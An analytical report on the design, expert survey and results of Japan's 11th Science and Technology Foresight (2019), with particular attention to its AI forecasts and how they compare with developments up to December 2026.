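# Japan's 11th Science and Technology Foresight (2019): its design, its expert survey and its forecasts for AI

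## Purpose, four-part design and the scan of trends

Foresight is the organised study of possible and desirable futures to inform present decisions. In science policy it usually means asking large numbers of experts which lines of research will matter, when they might produce results and what a government could do to help. Japan published its first national foresight exercise in 1971 and has produced a new one about every five years since. The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), a research institute of the Ministry of Education, Culture, Sports, Science and Technology (MEXT), took over with the fifth exercise, published in 1992. NISTEP carried out the eleventh between 2017 and 2019.

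Since 1996 the Japanese government has set out its research policy in five-year Basic Plans. NISTEP's *The 11th Science and Technology Foresight* (2019) states that the exercise aimed to provide basic information for debate on policy, including the 6th Science, Technology and Innovation Basic Plan. Two of the exercise's designers, Akaike and Yokoo (2019), in *第11回科学技術予測調査*, describe evidence-based policymaking as the largest task facing that plan. They note that papers and patents provide hard numbers about the present, but that numbers about the future are extrapolations and estimates. They argue that the subjective judgement of many informed people has some value as evidence when little else is available, and the exercise rests on that premise.

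Japanese policymakers were no longer convinced that they needed foresight exercises in the age of the internet, according to *Shaping the Future* (Cuhls, 2016), a history by a German foresight researcher whose institute had worked with NISTEP on earlier surveys. One criticism in an official evaluation was that policymakers did not know about the work at all.

### From technology to social need

When the surveys began, Japan was catching up with richer countries and companies did most of the research. The surveys gave firms and ministries a common picture of where technology was heading. Cuhls finds that they had no explicit role in public policy at that stage and affected research spending only indirectly. Yokoo and Kurogi (2020), in *第11回科学技術予測調査におけるバックキャストとフォーキャストの比較分析*, find that the first five surveys treated ethics, politics and culture as possible obstacles to a technology, while the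 next two asked what harm the technology might do.

From around 2000, the focus of the exercises gradually shifted from the kind of society technology would bring to the kind people wanted and the technology it would need. A government reorganisation in 2001 created a council under the prime minister with the power to set research priorities from the top, and policymakers increasingly wanted research spending to address social problems. For the seventh exercise (2001), three groups of experts from the social sciences and culture described future needs. The eighth (2005) included a separate study of social and economic needs alongside the expert survey, and its results informed the choice of priority fields for the third Basic Plan. In a study for the government's "Innovation 25" strategy of 2007, NISTEP for the first time chose a target society before looking for the technology, according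 to its *「科学技術予測調査の実施について」 参考資料* (2018), a set of slides for a ministry council.

The same slides describe a check on the early surveys. In December 2009, members of the ninth exercise's panels reviewed the research goals in the first five surveys and judged that about 70% had come true, at least in part. They ignored the predicted year, so the 70% can include goals achieved long after their predicted dates. Cuhls objects that if a government reads a forecast and drops a line of research, the goal is counted as a miss even though the exercise has done its job.

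### Why the 2019 exercise worked in both directions

By the eleventh exercise NISTEP had come to see the needs-first approach as too narrow. NISTEP's *第11回科学技術予測調査 S&T Foresight 2019 総合報告書* (2019), the full Japanese report, argues that a search starting from social demands alone will rarely turn up research with no present link to a social problem. It also gives little help in imagining new fields, or the new kinds of society that such fields might create. NISTEP therefore combined two procedures and gave each a specific meaning:

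- *Forecasting* starts from the present. It asks how promising science and technology will develop, and what society that development will bring about.
- *Backcasting* starts from a desired society in the future. It asks which science and technology would be needed to get there.

Forecasting in this sense covers more than putting a date on an invention, since it includes the further step from the invention to society.

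Yokoo and Kurogi later compared the results of forecasting and backcasting. Both led to the same familiar problems, such as ageing, disasters and sustainability. However, backcasting seldom identified basic technologies whose eventual use is hard to foresee, and forecasting produced little about contentment or the value of older ways of living. These differences support the decision to use both, though Yokoo and Kurogi were NISTEP staff assessing NISTEP's own design. Their paper also shows that although forecasting kept basic technologies on the list, the experts still rated them as less important than technologies tied to social problems. This is unsurprising, because the questionnaire asked how important each item was for achieving a desirable society.

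The two directions were also less balanced in practice than in the design. The expert survey had no step for describing a future society, so Yokoo and Kurogi had to infer social goals from the names of research areas to obtain a "forecast" society for their comparison.

### The four parts

| Part | Starting material | Product | Next use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Horizon scanning | Documents, databases, experts' observations | Trend lists, 140 "sign" stories, data sheets by subfield | Parts 2 and 3 |
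| 2. Visioning | Trend lists, sign stories, policy goals | 50 descriptions of Japan in 2040 and four values | Part 4 |
| 3. Delphi survey | Data sheets, the previous survey's topics | 702 research topics with expert ratings; 16 "close-up" research areas | Topics go to part 4 |
| 4. Scenario | The 50 descriptions and the 702 topics | A conceptual scenario of Japan in 2040, linked to 470 topics | Policy debate |

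A Delphi survey asks the same experts the same questions at least twice and shows them the group's earlier answers before they reply again. Visioning and the survey ran separately so that neither would determine the other's results, and the scenario then combined them. The scenario drew on the survey mainly for its list of topics. NISTEP scheduled the scenario workshop for 28 February 2019, the month the survey opened, so the people matching topics to visions would not yet have had the experts' ratings.

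The tenth exercise had used 2030 as its midpoint. For the eleventh, NISTEP looked ahead about 30 years, to 2050, and chose 2040 as the target year. It wanted to look a decade beyond the Basic Plan, which lasts five years and is written with the next ten in mind. It also chose 2040 because of Japan's ageing population. By then the children of the post-war baby boomers will be in their late sixties, and official projections had the number of older people peaking at 39.35 million in 2042. Other bodies were already debating pensions and the survival of local governments with 2040 in view, so a technological outlook for the same year could inform their discussions.

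NISTEP also took social conditions as given and studied only those parts of the future in which science and technology play a role. It assumed that Japan would make progress towards Society 5.0, the central goal of the fifth Basic Plan. The government defines this as a human-centred society that achieves economic growth and solves social problems together by closely merging cyberspace with physical space. The results on information technology can therefore show what might follow if the government's digital programme goes well, but they do not test whether it will.

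A steering committee of 11 set the overall policy and discussed the combined results. Its chair was Michinari Hamaguchi, president of the Japan Science and Technology Agency, a research funder. Its vice-chair was Ryo Sudo, executive director of an industry council on competitiveness. Seven of the other nine members each chaired a field panel. The remaining two brought knowledge of science policy and of public involvement.

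The seven panels had 74 members in all, and they held much of the practical power: they wrote the topics and interpreted the answers. Their fields were:

- health, medicine and life sciences
- agriculture, forestry, fisheries, food and biotechnology
- environment, resources and energy
- ICT, analytics and services
- materials, devices and processes
- cities, architecture, civil engineering and transport
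- space, oceans, earth and basic science

The panels drew on industry to different degrees, according to the membership lists in NISTEP's slides. The materials panel included people from the steelmaker JFE, the chemical company Showa Denko, the telecoms group NTT and Toyota's central research laboratory. The ICT panel, which was responsible for AI, had no members listed under a company's name. Of its 13 members, ten had university posts, two were from public research institutes and one was from a non-profit organisation. Several were leading specialists, including Masashi Sugiyama, head of the AI centre at the public research institute RIKEN, but the panel's membership was narrow for a field in which companies do so much of the development.

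### Horizon scanning

Horizon scanning is the systematic collection of trends and early signs of change. NISTEP had tried it in the tenth exercise (2015), with little success. Its report on the later scan, *第11回科学技術予測調査 科学技術や社会のトレンド把握* (2020), gives two reasons: the earlier scan was done only once, although spotting change requires repeated observation, and the plan had no step for using the findings in later stages. The organisers also came away from the tenth exercise with the impression that both society and technology were changing faster. For the eleventh, they made scanning a separate part, with named recipients for each product. They could also draw on KIDSASHI, a standing scanning service that NISTEP had launched in 2016.

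NISTEP sorted its material into "outlooks", which experts or the public already broadly accept, and "signs", which only a few people have noticed. It also distinguished neutral descriptions of where things are heading from statements of what someone wants to happen.

The visioning workshop received the more readable material. In November 2017 staff reviewed existing reports and listed large trends under five headings: society, economy, science and technology, environment, and politics. They drew up a second list from the stated goals of government plans and business associations. The material also included findings from two earlier sets of workshops, one on the future of the world (about 60 people from 14 countries and international bodies) and one on the future of Japanese regions (about 340 people at six sites).

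The signs were 140 short stories, each on a one-page template with a theme, a summary, a likely impact, keywords and sources. Workshop participants wrote some in advance and NISTEP staff wrote the rest. About a quarter concerned health and daily life. The themes ranged from a society without hospitals to a tax on AI and robots that would fund public services. One story described automatic text generation as AI that interprets and explains data.

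The topic panels received something quite different: data sheets that a computer had compiled for individual subfields, in time for the panels' first meetings in September and October 2018. The main sources were:

- about 140,000 press releases, from a daily crawl of the websites of 280 Japanese universities, research institutes, support bodies and university spin-offs
- about 270,000 projects in KAKEN, the database of Japan's main scheme of research grants, up to 2017
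- projects from 2013 to 2017 under funding programmes with centrally chosen themes
- about 45,000 sets of minutes from parliament and government councils

NISTEP added to these the 932 topics from the tenth survey and the Japan Science and Technology Agency's survey of research fields. The panels also had material outside the data sheets. MEXT slides list 233 KIDSASHI signals, 54 articles from NISTEP's magazine and 895 active research areas from its Science Map, an analysis of published papers.

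The selection worked as follows. Staff first chose provisional keywords for each subfield. For data science and AI these included "machine learning", "deep learning", "symbolic processing" and "image recognition". The software then extracted the noun phrases from every document and turned each into a vector of 300 numbers with fastText, a tool from Facebook that gives similar vectors to words found in similar contexts. Adding up the vectors of a document's phrases and scaling the sum to length one gave a vector for the whole document. The measure of relatedness between a query *q* and a document *d* was the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

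cos(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| |*d*|)

The closer the value is to 1, the closer the match. For each subfield the system listed the ten best matches from most sources and the hundred best from the grants database. Unlike an ordinary keyword search, the system can answer a query for "artificial intelligence" with documents that mention only machine learning. According to NISTEP, it also catches a common Japanese typing error that turns "artificial" into "population".

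The scan still has blind spots. Grants and government plans cover only subjects that somebody has already decided deserve money or attention, so the newest ideas are the least likely to appear. The keywords came partly from the previous survey's topics, and ranking by similarity favours material that resembles them. Most of the crawled sources were Japanese, so the panels could learn about work inside foreign company laboratories only through published papers or their members' own knowledge. The exercise was also somewhat circular, because it drew on government plans and council minutes but was meant to inform the next government plan. The sign stories were the best protection against these problems, but they went to the workshop and not to the topic panels. Coverage was also uneven, as NISTEP published data sheets for 46 subfields in six fields but none for cities and transport.

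The scan had less influence than its place in the design suggests. NISTEP concedes that the workshop participants and the panels made only partial use of the material. Workshop participants received it on the day, didn't have time to take it all in, and in many groups worked mainly from stories their own members had written. The panels had a large amount of text that gave no overview and didn't show how a subject had changed over the years. The data sheets did not lead directly to any new topics.

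## The expert survey: topics, respondents and general results

The survey covered 702 topics, each a research and development goal that one of the seven panels thought important for the future and possible by 2050. The panels could draw on the scan's data sheets and the topics of the tenth survey, and workshops with learned societies supplied more candidates. When a candidate also concerned another field, the panel passed it on to that field's panel. NISTEP cut the number of fields from eight to seven because the old "service society" field overlapped with ICT. The topics were divided into 59 subfields, with 95 to 107 topics in each field.

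Some topics are much more precise than others. One is a battery for electric cars that lasts 15 years and costs no more than 5,000 yen per kilowatt-hour, and anyone with the data can check whether a battery meets those criteria. Another is "diverse functional foods" for an ageing society, and two experts could easily disagree about whether that has been achieved.

The subfields also vary in size, from 5 topics on the design of future society to 28 on extracting, saving and recycling resources. NISTEP created the subfields for respondents' convenience and does not treat them as a classification of science. The percentage of topics forecast to come true by a given year therefore depends partly on how finely each panel divided its subject.

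### The questionnaire

Respondents stated how expert they were in a topic and then answered six questions about it. NISTEP's overview slides, *第11回科学技術予測調査 ST Foresight 2019 の概要*, give the questions' wording and answer options.

| Question | Answer options |
|---|---|
| Importance to Japan now, for achieving a desirable society in 30 years | Very high, high, neither, low, very low, don't know |
| Japan's present international competitiveness | Same as above |
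| Technical realization: when, anywhere in the world | Already realized; 2025 or earlier; 2026–2030; 2031–2035; 2036–2040; 2041–2045; 2046–2050; 2051 or later; will not happen; don't know |
| Policy measures for technical realization (any number) | Training and securing people; more research funding; research infrastructure; domestic cooperation; international cooperation and standards; legislation; work on ethical, legal and social issues (ELSI); other |
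| Social realization: when, in Japan | Same time bands as above |
| Policy measures for social realization (any number) | As for technical realization, but with business subsidies and a better business environment in place of research funding and infrastructure |

A topic counts as technically realized once researchers in a laboratory can see how to develop the technology, or once scientists have explained the phenomenon in question. It is socially realized when people can use the result as a product or service. For some topics social realization means widespread use, and for topics that are not technologies it can mean a new institution, an ethical norm or a public consensus. A Japanese-led project abroad also counts.

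### Who answered

NISTEP ran the survey online and centred recruitment on its own standing network of about 2,000 experts. It also asked about 90 learned societies to publicize the survey, and used researchmap, a database of researchers, to ask more than 100,000 people to take part. The Science Council of Japan, the business federation Keidanren and an industry council on competitiveness also passed on the invitation.

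The first round ran from 20 February to 25 March 2019 and drew 6,697 respondents, of whom 5,352 answered again in the second round, from 16 May to 14 June. A proper response rate can't be calculated because the invitations went out through many overlapping mailing lists, but the first-round total is less than 7% of the number of people invited through researchmap alone.

Of the 5,352 respondents, 69% worked at universities, 17% at public research bodies, 10% at companies and 4% elsewhere. Most (87%) worked mainly in research and development, while 5% worked mainly in management. People in their forties and fifties made up 63% and people in their twenties 2%. Men made up 86%.

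To compare the survey with earlier ones, NISTEP added up the respondents in every field, counting people once for each field they answered in, for a total of 6,988. On this basis, companies and "other" employers supplied 15.2% of responses, down from 36.4% in the tenth survey and 38.3% in the ninth. The academic share rose from 49.1% in the tenth survey to 67.3%, while the share of people mainly in management fell from 14.1% to 4.6%.

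The mass invitation through researchmap probably explains much of this shift, but not all of it, because the number of responses from companies and others also fell, from about 2,200 to about 1,060. The loss matters most for the questions on social realization and competitiveness. A university chemist may know when a material will work in the laboratory but have little idea what it costs to manufacture or what a foreign competitor is about to launch.

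Respondents also chose their own subjects. A battery researcher is more likely than other people to answer questions about batteries and knows more about them, but also has reasons to consider them important and close to success. NISTEP's *The 8th Science and Technology Foresight Survey Summary* (2005) had already included an analysis of how robust its results were to bias from respondents' expertise.

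### What the second round added

Cuhls notes that the main purpose of the Delphi method was to estimate when technologies would arrive. In *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, Yokoo and Koshiba compared the first-round and second-round answers from the previous survey. Only the forecast dates changed noticeably. The median year changed for about 20% of topics, usually moving two or three years later, and the range of answers narrowed for about half. Changes were most common for social realization and for distant dates. The tenth survey's main analysis used the first-round answers because NISTEP wanted a wide range of opinion, whereas the eleventh relied on the second round.

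Narrower answers are not necessarily more accurate. Respondents who move towards the group may have learned from it or may be deferring to it, and the totals don't show which. Experts across a field can also make the same mistake, such as overlooking a new method that will make an old obstacle irrelevant. One in five first-round respondents did not return, and if people with unusual views were more likely to drop out, the range would have narrowed even if nobody changed their mind.

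The forecasts also assume that present conditions continue ("as is"), according to a diagram in the MEXT slides of July 2019.

### How ratings become scores and years

The importance and competitiveness scores are averages, with "very high" worth 2, "high" 1, "neither" 0, "low" −1 and "very low" −2. Suppose that 100 people rate an invented topic: 30 choose "very high", 40 "high", 20 "neither", 8 "low" and 2 "very low". The score is

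(30 × 2 + 40 × 1 + 20 × 0 + 8 × (−1) + 2 × (−2)) / 100 = 0.88

The score would also be 0.88 if 88 people had chosen "high" and 12 "neither", so the average doesn't show whether the experts disagreed.

The published years are medians, the point with half the answers before it and half after. Since respondents chose five-year bands, getting to a single year takes an extra step. NISTEP does not set out that step in its overview, so the following example uses the usual textbook method, which spreads the answers evenly across the band. Suppose that 100 people date another invented topic:

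| Answer | People | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Already realized, or 2025 or earlier | 20 | 20 |
| 2026–2030 | 40 | 60 |
| 2031–2035 | 24 | 84 |
| 2036 or later | 16 | 100 |

The median falls at the 50th answer. Twenty people chose 2025 or earlier, so it lies 30 answers into the next five-year band, which holds 40. That puts it 30/40 × 5 = 3.75 years after the end of 2025, in the autumn of 2029.

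If another 20 people answered "will not happen", the median would stay in 2029 if the calculation left them out. If it treated them as later than every date, the halfway point would become 60 answers and the median would move to the end of 2030. Similarly, counting ten "don't know" answers as zeros would lower the score of 0.88 above to 0.80. Because the figures depend on choices like these and on five-year bands, a difference of a year or two between topics means little.

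### Importance and competitiveness

| Field | Responses | From companies and others | Average importance | Average competitiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health, medicine, life sciences | 1,887 | 9.9% | 0.89 | 0.27 |
| Agriculture, food, biotechnology | 714 | 11.5% | 0.74 | 0.33 |
| Environment, resources, energy | 834 | 18.7% | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| ICT, analytics, services | 794 | 22.2% | 0.86 | 0.11 |
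| Materials, devices, processes | 1,142 | 19.5% | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Cities, civil engineering, transport | 477 | 23.7% | 0.94 | 0.49 |
| Space, oceans, earth, basic science | 1,140 | 11.0% | 0.87 | 0.58 |

Importance varies little between fields, as one would expect, since the panels had already left out topics they thought unimportant. Competitiveness varies more, from 0.11 for ICT to 0.58 for space, oceans, earth and basic science. NISTEP warns that comparing fields is difficult because largely different groups of people rated them. A score of 0.5 from materials scientists may not mean the same as 0.5 from doctors.

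Within fields, the ratings closely follow Japan's circumstances. Preventing and treating age-related loss of movement scored 1.56 for importance, and treating Alzheimer's disease before symptoms appear scored 1.55. Non-destructive on-site inspection of infrastructure scored 1.53, while detailed hazard maps and judging which volcanoes are likely to erupt next each scored 1.51. The highest competitiveness scores went to established strengths in engineering and measurement, including controlling how tall buildings sway in long earthquakes (1.16) and a network of extremely precise optical clocks (1.11).

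NISTEP also divided the topics into thirds by importance and by competitiveness. 135 topics were in the top third for both, compared with the roughly 78 expected if the two scores were unrelated, and another 117 were in the bottom third for both. This may be because Japan has become strong in the areas it considers important, or because respondents tend to rate their own specialities highly on everything. Of the 38 topics in the top third for importance and the bottom third for competitiveness, 21 were in ICT.

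Another 37 topics had the opposite pattern, with high competitiveness and low importance. Their average importance was 0.55, still positive on the survey's scale. The survey asked how important each topic was to Japan now for a desirable society. NISTEP thinks this wording may have lowered the scores of topics whose success is hard to foresee, that have no visible link to society or that would mainly find markets abroad. The topic of why the universe contains more matter than antimatter, for example, scored 1.07 for competitiveness and 0.53 for importance. NISTEP warns readers not to follow low ratings mechanically and advises them to consider whether a breakthrough or overseas demand could make a topic important later.

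The warning is well founded and applies beyond those 37 topics. A ministry that simply funded the topics rated most important would be especially likely to pass over basic research, which needs public money most.

### When the experts expected results

| | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical realization, somewhere in the world | 76% of topics | 97% |
| Social realization, in Japan | 39% | 87% |

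A topic counts toward these percentages if its median forecast year falls on or before the date given. The figures don't mean that experts gave each topic a 76% chance of success by 2030. For a topic with a median of exactly 2030, roughly half of those who gave a date expected it later.

For most of the highest-rated topics, the forecast gap between laboratory and use is one to three years. NISTEP's lists include some longer gaps, such as five years for imaging brain function cell by cell without surgery (2030 in the laboratory, 2035 in use). These figures are optimistic for medicine and infrastructure, where trials, approval and construction take time. They also call for caution because few respondents came from companies.

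NISTEP designed the survey to look as far as 2050, but only 23 topics have a median date for technical realization after 2035. Eleven of these are in environment, resources and energy, and none are in ICT. Six of the 23 have a median after 2040. Fusion power has the latest, at 2047. Four topics have a median of 2043: cities built on the sea, buildings in space and on the Moon and Mars, a tested theory of quantum gravity, and an understanding of the nature of dark energy. The sixth, using accelerators to reduce high-level nuclear waste, has a median of 2041.

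The survey has many forecasts for the 2020s and early 2030s but very few for the decade after its target year. Experts may find it hard to name a specific goal they expect to take 25 years. If so, the small number of forecasts for the 2040s reflects the limits of the method more than any expected slowdown in research.

Respondents most often chose training people, research funding and research infrastructure as ways to speed up technical realization. They called for legislation mainly in ICT and in cities and transport.

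### How earlier surveys turned out

NISTEP's 2009 review of the first five surveys found a success rate of about 70%, and is the best-known evidence that such surveys work. According to a 2010 NISTEP article, success rates were high for topics in the environment, safety, health and life sciences, and low for transport and energy. Topics that experts had expected to be realised early were more likely to come true, and topics they had rated as unimportant were less likely to. That last finding might reflect the experts' good judgement, or the topics they rated as unimportant might have received less money.

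Technical difficulty was the most common reason for failure. Cost was often an additional reason in energy, infrastructure, space and the oceans. In communications, some goals failed because a different technology had made them unnecessary.

The 70% also includes many partial successes. According to NISTEP, the fifth survey's topics had a lower realization rate after 20 years than the first survey's. The accompanying figures appear to show that the share fully realized fell from 28% to 10%, while the share partly realized rose from 36% to 58%. Later panels may have set harder or more complicated goals, or later judges may have been stricter.

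Because the review ignored the predicted years, it offers only indirect support to the 2019 survey, whose main results are dates.

Testing the forecast dates would not be simple, as an example in NISTEP's slides shows. In the fifth survey, published in 1992, experts predicted that a technique for inserting foreign genes at any chosen position on a human chromosome would exist by 2008. According to the slides, the first gene-editing tool of this kind, zinc-finger nucleases, appeared in 1996, and the far more convenient CRISPR/Cas9 in 2013. The forecast was therefore twelve years too late or five years too early, depending on how well the technique had to work. The term "genome editing" did not appear in a topic until the tenth survey in 2015.

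NISTEP later commissioned a more careful check of the fifth, sixth and seventh surveys. According to NISTEP's contractor, assessors first judged each topic and then searched public sources for evidence that it had come true. When they could not judge a topic objectively, they sent experts a questionnaire about it. They settled the final ratings at meetings. The contractor also reports that the success rate in the earlier reviews was about two thirds.

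### The follow-up after COVID-19

The survey closed about half a year before the COVID-19 pandemic began. In September 2020, NISTEP asked 1,363 experts, about a quarter of the number who completed the 2019 survey, how the pandemic had changed the importance and prospects of all 702 topics. These experts were answering during an emergency. NISTEP presents their answers as possible changes and does not use them to revise the 2019 results.

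Importance scores spread out. The highest went to infectious disease and other health emergencies, ways of working, and information security. NISTEP found that technologies experts had expected early might come sooner, and those they had expected late might come later still. Technologies for health emergencies and for automating work or moving it online were among those that might come sooner. Delays were possible in parts of energy conversion, space and deep-sea work, advanced materials and measurement. NISTEP concluded that the difficult long-term subjects would need steady support.

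## How AI and information technology were framed and forecast

The panel for ICT, analytics and services wrote 107 topics in 11 subfields, and 794 people answered questions about them. The ICT field includes topics from quantum computers and optical fibre to freelance work, online shopping and electronic voting, because it absorbed the old "service society" field. AI shares a subfield with data science, but many topics about its use are in other subfields. The averages below combine NISTEP's scores for the individual topics.

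| Subfield | Topics | Average importance | Average competitiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design of future society | 5 | 0.80 | −0.15 |
| Data science and AI | 11 | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| Computer systems | 12 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Connected devices and robotics | 9 | 1.08 | 0.59 |
| Network infrastructure | 11 | 1.02 | 0.41 |
| Security and privacy | 10 | 1.17 | 0.16 |
| Service science | 12 | 0.66 | 0.04 |
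| Industry, business and management | 10 | 0.56 | −0.33 |
| Support for policy and institutional design | 8 | 0.80 | −0.12 |
| Putting technology to use in society | 10 | 1.08 | −0.11 |
| Human–computer interaction | 9 | 0.62 | 0.39 |

The field's average score for competitiveness was low, at 0.11, but scores within the field varied widely. Respondents thought Japan was strong in robots and communications networks, and placed it almost exactly in the middle of the scale on AI. The lowest scores went to new ways of doing business, such as running nearly all commerce on a few global platforms (−0.59) and having 30% of workers freelance (−0.64).

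Respondents also rated Japan as more competitive on topics that gave AI a body or a face. A virtual receptionist that people can't easily tell from a human scored 0.63 for competitiveness, while natural dialogue, which the receptionist would need, scored only 0.14. The receptionist topic had 88 respondents and the dialogue topic had 242. They may have been largely different people, so the gap may partly reflect who answered.

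NISTEP found no strong correlation between importance and competitiveness in this field. Extracting information from free text, for example, scored 1.28 for importance and 0.03 for competitiveness.

Respondents rated the use of AI, connected devices and robots to overcome labour shortages in farming as the most important topic in the field (1.57). Keeping intruders out of the control systems of infrastructure and vehicles came next (1.56), followed by robots that inspect buildings and infrastructure (1.50). According to NISTEP, many of the highest-scoring topics were close to practical use or to people's daily activities.

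### The main AI topics

| Topic | Respondents | Importance | Technical realization (world) | Social realization (Japan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning platforms that beginners can use | 208 | 0.77 | 2024 | 2025 |
| Standard development environments for AI software | 194 | 0.67 | 2024 | 2027 |
| Extracting wanted information from natural images | 217 | 1.12 | 2025 | 2028 |
| Extracting wanted information from free text and conversation | 252 | 1.28 | 2026 | 2029 |
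| Generating text, images and sound that seem natural to people | 199 | 0.74 | 2027 | 2029 |
| Judging the reliability of online information | 70 | 1.04 | 2027 | 2029 |
| AI secretarial work | 152 | 0.92 | 2027 | 2030 |
| Natural dialogue with people | 242 | 0.98 | 2028 | 2030 |
| A theory of how deep learning optimizes and generalizes | 216 | 0.97 | 2028 | 2030 |
| Automatic programming | 115 | 1.12 | 2029 | 2032 |
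| About 30% of the working generation not working because of AI | 104 | 0.46 | 2032 | 2036 |
| Social consensus on the relationship between machines and humans | 77 | 0.95 | 2035 | 2035 |

The table lists what is now called generative AI as generating text, images and sound. Its importance score of 0.74 was below the field average of 0.86 and the third lowest of the 11 topics in the AI subfield. Extracting information from existing text scored highest in that subfield. Respondents apparently valued AI more for making sense of existing material than for producing new material. Judging the reliability of online information also had a higher importance score than generation, and the two topics had the same median date.

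Some topics combine several goals. The one on AI secretarial work covers carrying out budgets, arranging meetings for many people, preparing documents, and drafting proposals and reports. The one on automatic programming covers AI that generates, debugs, verifies and tests programs, a dramatic rise in software productivity, and a single place to find and download the world's open-source modules. Experts had to choose one date for each topic, even if they expected its goals to be met years apart.

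### Policy measures

Respondents thought progress in AI techniques depended mainly on skills and money. An average of 73% across the 11 topics in the AI subfield chose training people as a way to speed up technical realization. Far fewer thought legislation (23%) or work on ethical, legal and social issues (19%) would be needed to bring the results into use in Japan. For generating text, images and sound, both figures were 26%.

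Respondents called for legislation much more often on other topics in the field. ICT accounted for eight of the ten topics in the survey for which respondents most often called for legislation to achieve technical realization. Most of the eight concerned money, identity, property or government. Online identification secure enough for every election ranked first, with 81% calling for legislation for technical realization and 90% for social realization. For using AI to draft and amend laws, the figures were 64% and 77%.

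The way the panel divided its subject may explain part of this contrast. It put AI techniques in one subfield and most of their social consequences in others, so someone who answered only questions about text generation never had to consider its effect on jobs or public debate. The questionnaire also covered measures that would help to realize a topic, but it gave respondents who wanted rules to restrain a technology no obvious way to say so.

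### Two topics about society

The topic on machines and humans describes a future in which people reach a consensus on their relationship with AI and robots and establish a new set of "three principles for machines", apparently an echo of Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics. Legislation would follow, and machines and people would coexist cooperatively in a stable social and economic system.

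The median forecast was 2035 for both technical and social realization, which makes sense because there is little to develop in a laboratory. No ICT topic had a later date for technical realization. Many respondents chose legislation (68% for technical realization, 71% for social) and work on ethical, legal and social issues (62% and 69%). In NISTEP's list for the whole survey, only the topic on the ethics of using genome information from newborns had a higher share choosing ethical, legal and social work for technical realization.

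These answers show wide agreement among the 77 respondents that the issue needs law and ethics, but the date is hard to interpret. A country could pass detailed laws while its public remained divided, or reach a consensus that soon broke down when a new generation of AI arrived. The survey has no rule for deciding whether the topic would count as realized in either case.

The second topic describes a society in which AI automates most work and about 30% of the working generation does not work. Respondents expected this to be technically possible in 2032 and to happen in Japan in 2036. To make it happen in society, 59% called for legislation and 52% for work on ethical, legal and social issues.

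This topic combines a forecast about machines with one about employment. A respondent who expected AI to automate most tasks, but people to move to other jobs or work shorter hours, had no suitable answer. The low importance score of 0.46 could mean either that respondents found such a society undesirable or that they thought other problems were more urgent. The median also does not show how many respondents chose "will not happen", an answer that matters more here than for most topics.

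### What the list left out

None of the 107 topics concerns general AI (a system that can do most kinds of intellectual work), people losing control of AI, research to make AI systems behave as their makers intend, or ways to explain an AI system's decisions. The topic on machines and humans comes closest, but it describes the desired settlement and no technical work that might make AI safe. The security topics deal with intruders, malware, dishonest insiders and personal data. One would use AI to detect malware, but none deals with attackers using AI.

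The survey looked ahead to 2050, so its time limit does not explain why it had no topic on general AI. Even after several years of rapid progress, many forecasters still give dates near that limit. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported forecasts in June 2026 for AI that outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. If it arrives this century, the median expert expected it in 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with a strong record in forecasting contests, expected it in 2047. The ICT panel could have included such a topic and let respondents choose a late date or "will not happen".

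The panel listed conversing, writing, summarizing and programming as separate research goals, each with its own dates, and did not describe a single model that could do them all. This was a reasonable description of the field in 2018, but it made little allowance for one method achieving several goals together.

### The forecasts in December 2026

Most of the forecast dates have not passed, so most topics cannot yet be late. Of the 107 topics, 18 had a median date for technical realization between 2024 and 2026, and only one, machine-learning platforms for beginners, had a median date for social realization by 2026. A topic forecast for 2028 may already have arrived early, but it cannot count as late for at least another year. Some topics would arrive early even if the dates were well judged overall, so a list of early arrivals does not prove that the experts were generally too cautious.

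Some errors were still large. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. In *生成AIや人工知能に関するデルファイ調査検索による科学技術予測の推移*, 岸本 and 富澤 (2025), both of NISTEP, describe it as conversing so naturally that users feel they are talking to a person. If that description is accurate, natural dialogue was technically realized more than five years before the median forecast of 2028, and was available to people in Japan about seven years before the median forecast of 2030 for social realization.

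Generation also came earlier than forecast. Respondents expected it to be technically feasible in 2027 and in use in society by 2029. *人工知能研究の新潮流 2025* (2025), from the Japan Science and Technology Agency's strategy centre (CRDS), dates the breakthrough of generative AI to 2022 and finds that it greatly widened the use of AI. Respondents had allowed two years between laboratory and use for both dialogue and generation, but companies could offer the new models over the internet almost at once. Japan's middling competitiveness did not delay their use there, because people could use foreign services.

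Automatic programming has largely arrived before 2029, the forecast date for its technical realization. As of December 2026, AI agents write, test and debug software, and often complete work that would take a skilled programmer a day or longer. It is less clear how much this raises the output of whole organizations, and the single source for all open-source modules is a separate matter. AI can also do most of the secretarial tasks on the panel's list, although it is easier to let AI prepare a budget document than to give it authority to spend the money. Social realization in Japan, forecast for 2030, depends on how many organizations are willing to hand over such work.

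Respondents expected natural dialogue and a theory of deep learning in the same year. Dialogue came first, without a complete explanation of why such large networks generalize as well as they do. The forecast dates for the theory and for a dependable way to judge online information have not yet passed, but tools for producing convincing falsehoods arrived years before the second of those dates.

The topics already due give a more mixed picture:

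- **Beginners' platforms (2024 in the laboratory, 2025 in Japan).** Both dates have passed, and the goal has been met. People can now direct AI systems in ordinary language, which is easier than the platforms the panel probably had in mind.
- **Standard development environments (2024).** Programmers share a small number of widely used tools, but there is no single standard. The verdict depends on how much uniformity the topic requires.
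- **Information from images (2025) and from free text (2026).** Current models do both well enough to meet a reasonable reading of the topics. Neither was due in Japanese society until 2028 or 2029.
- **Inspection robots (2025).** Robots and drones can take over some dangerous or expensive inspections. The social date, 2027, is a harder test because it concerns regular use.
- **Driverless farming (2026) and unmanned factories, shops, warehouses and deliveries (2026).** Working examples exist, but both topics also call for widespread adoption, which has not happened for the full range of activities. On a strict reading they are late, while on the survey's laboratory definition they are roughly on time.

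The forecasts were least accurate for general-purpose language and image models. They look more accurate for robots and for changes that need new equipment or institutions, though most of the dates forecast for these have not yet arrived. Scoring the whole field fairly would require judging all 107 topics by fixed criteria, including the many unrelated to AI.

### What the 12th survey changed

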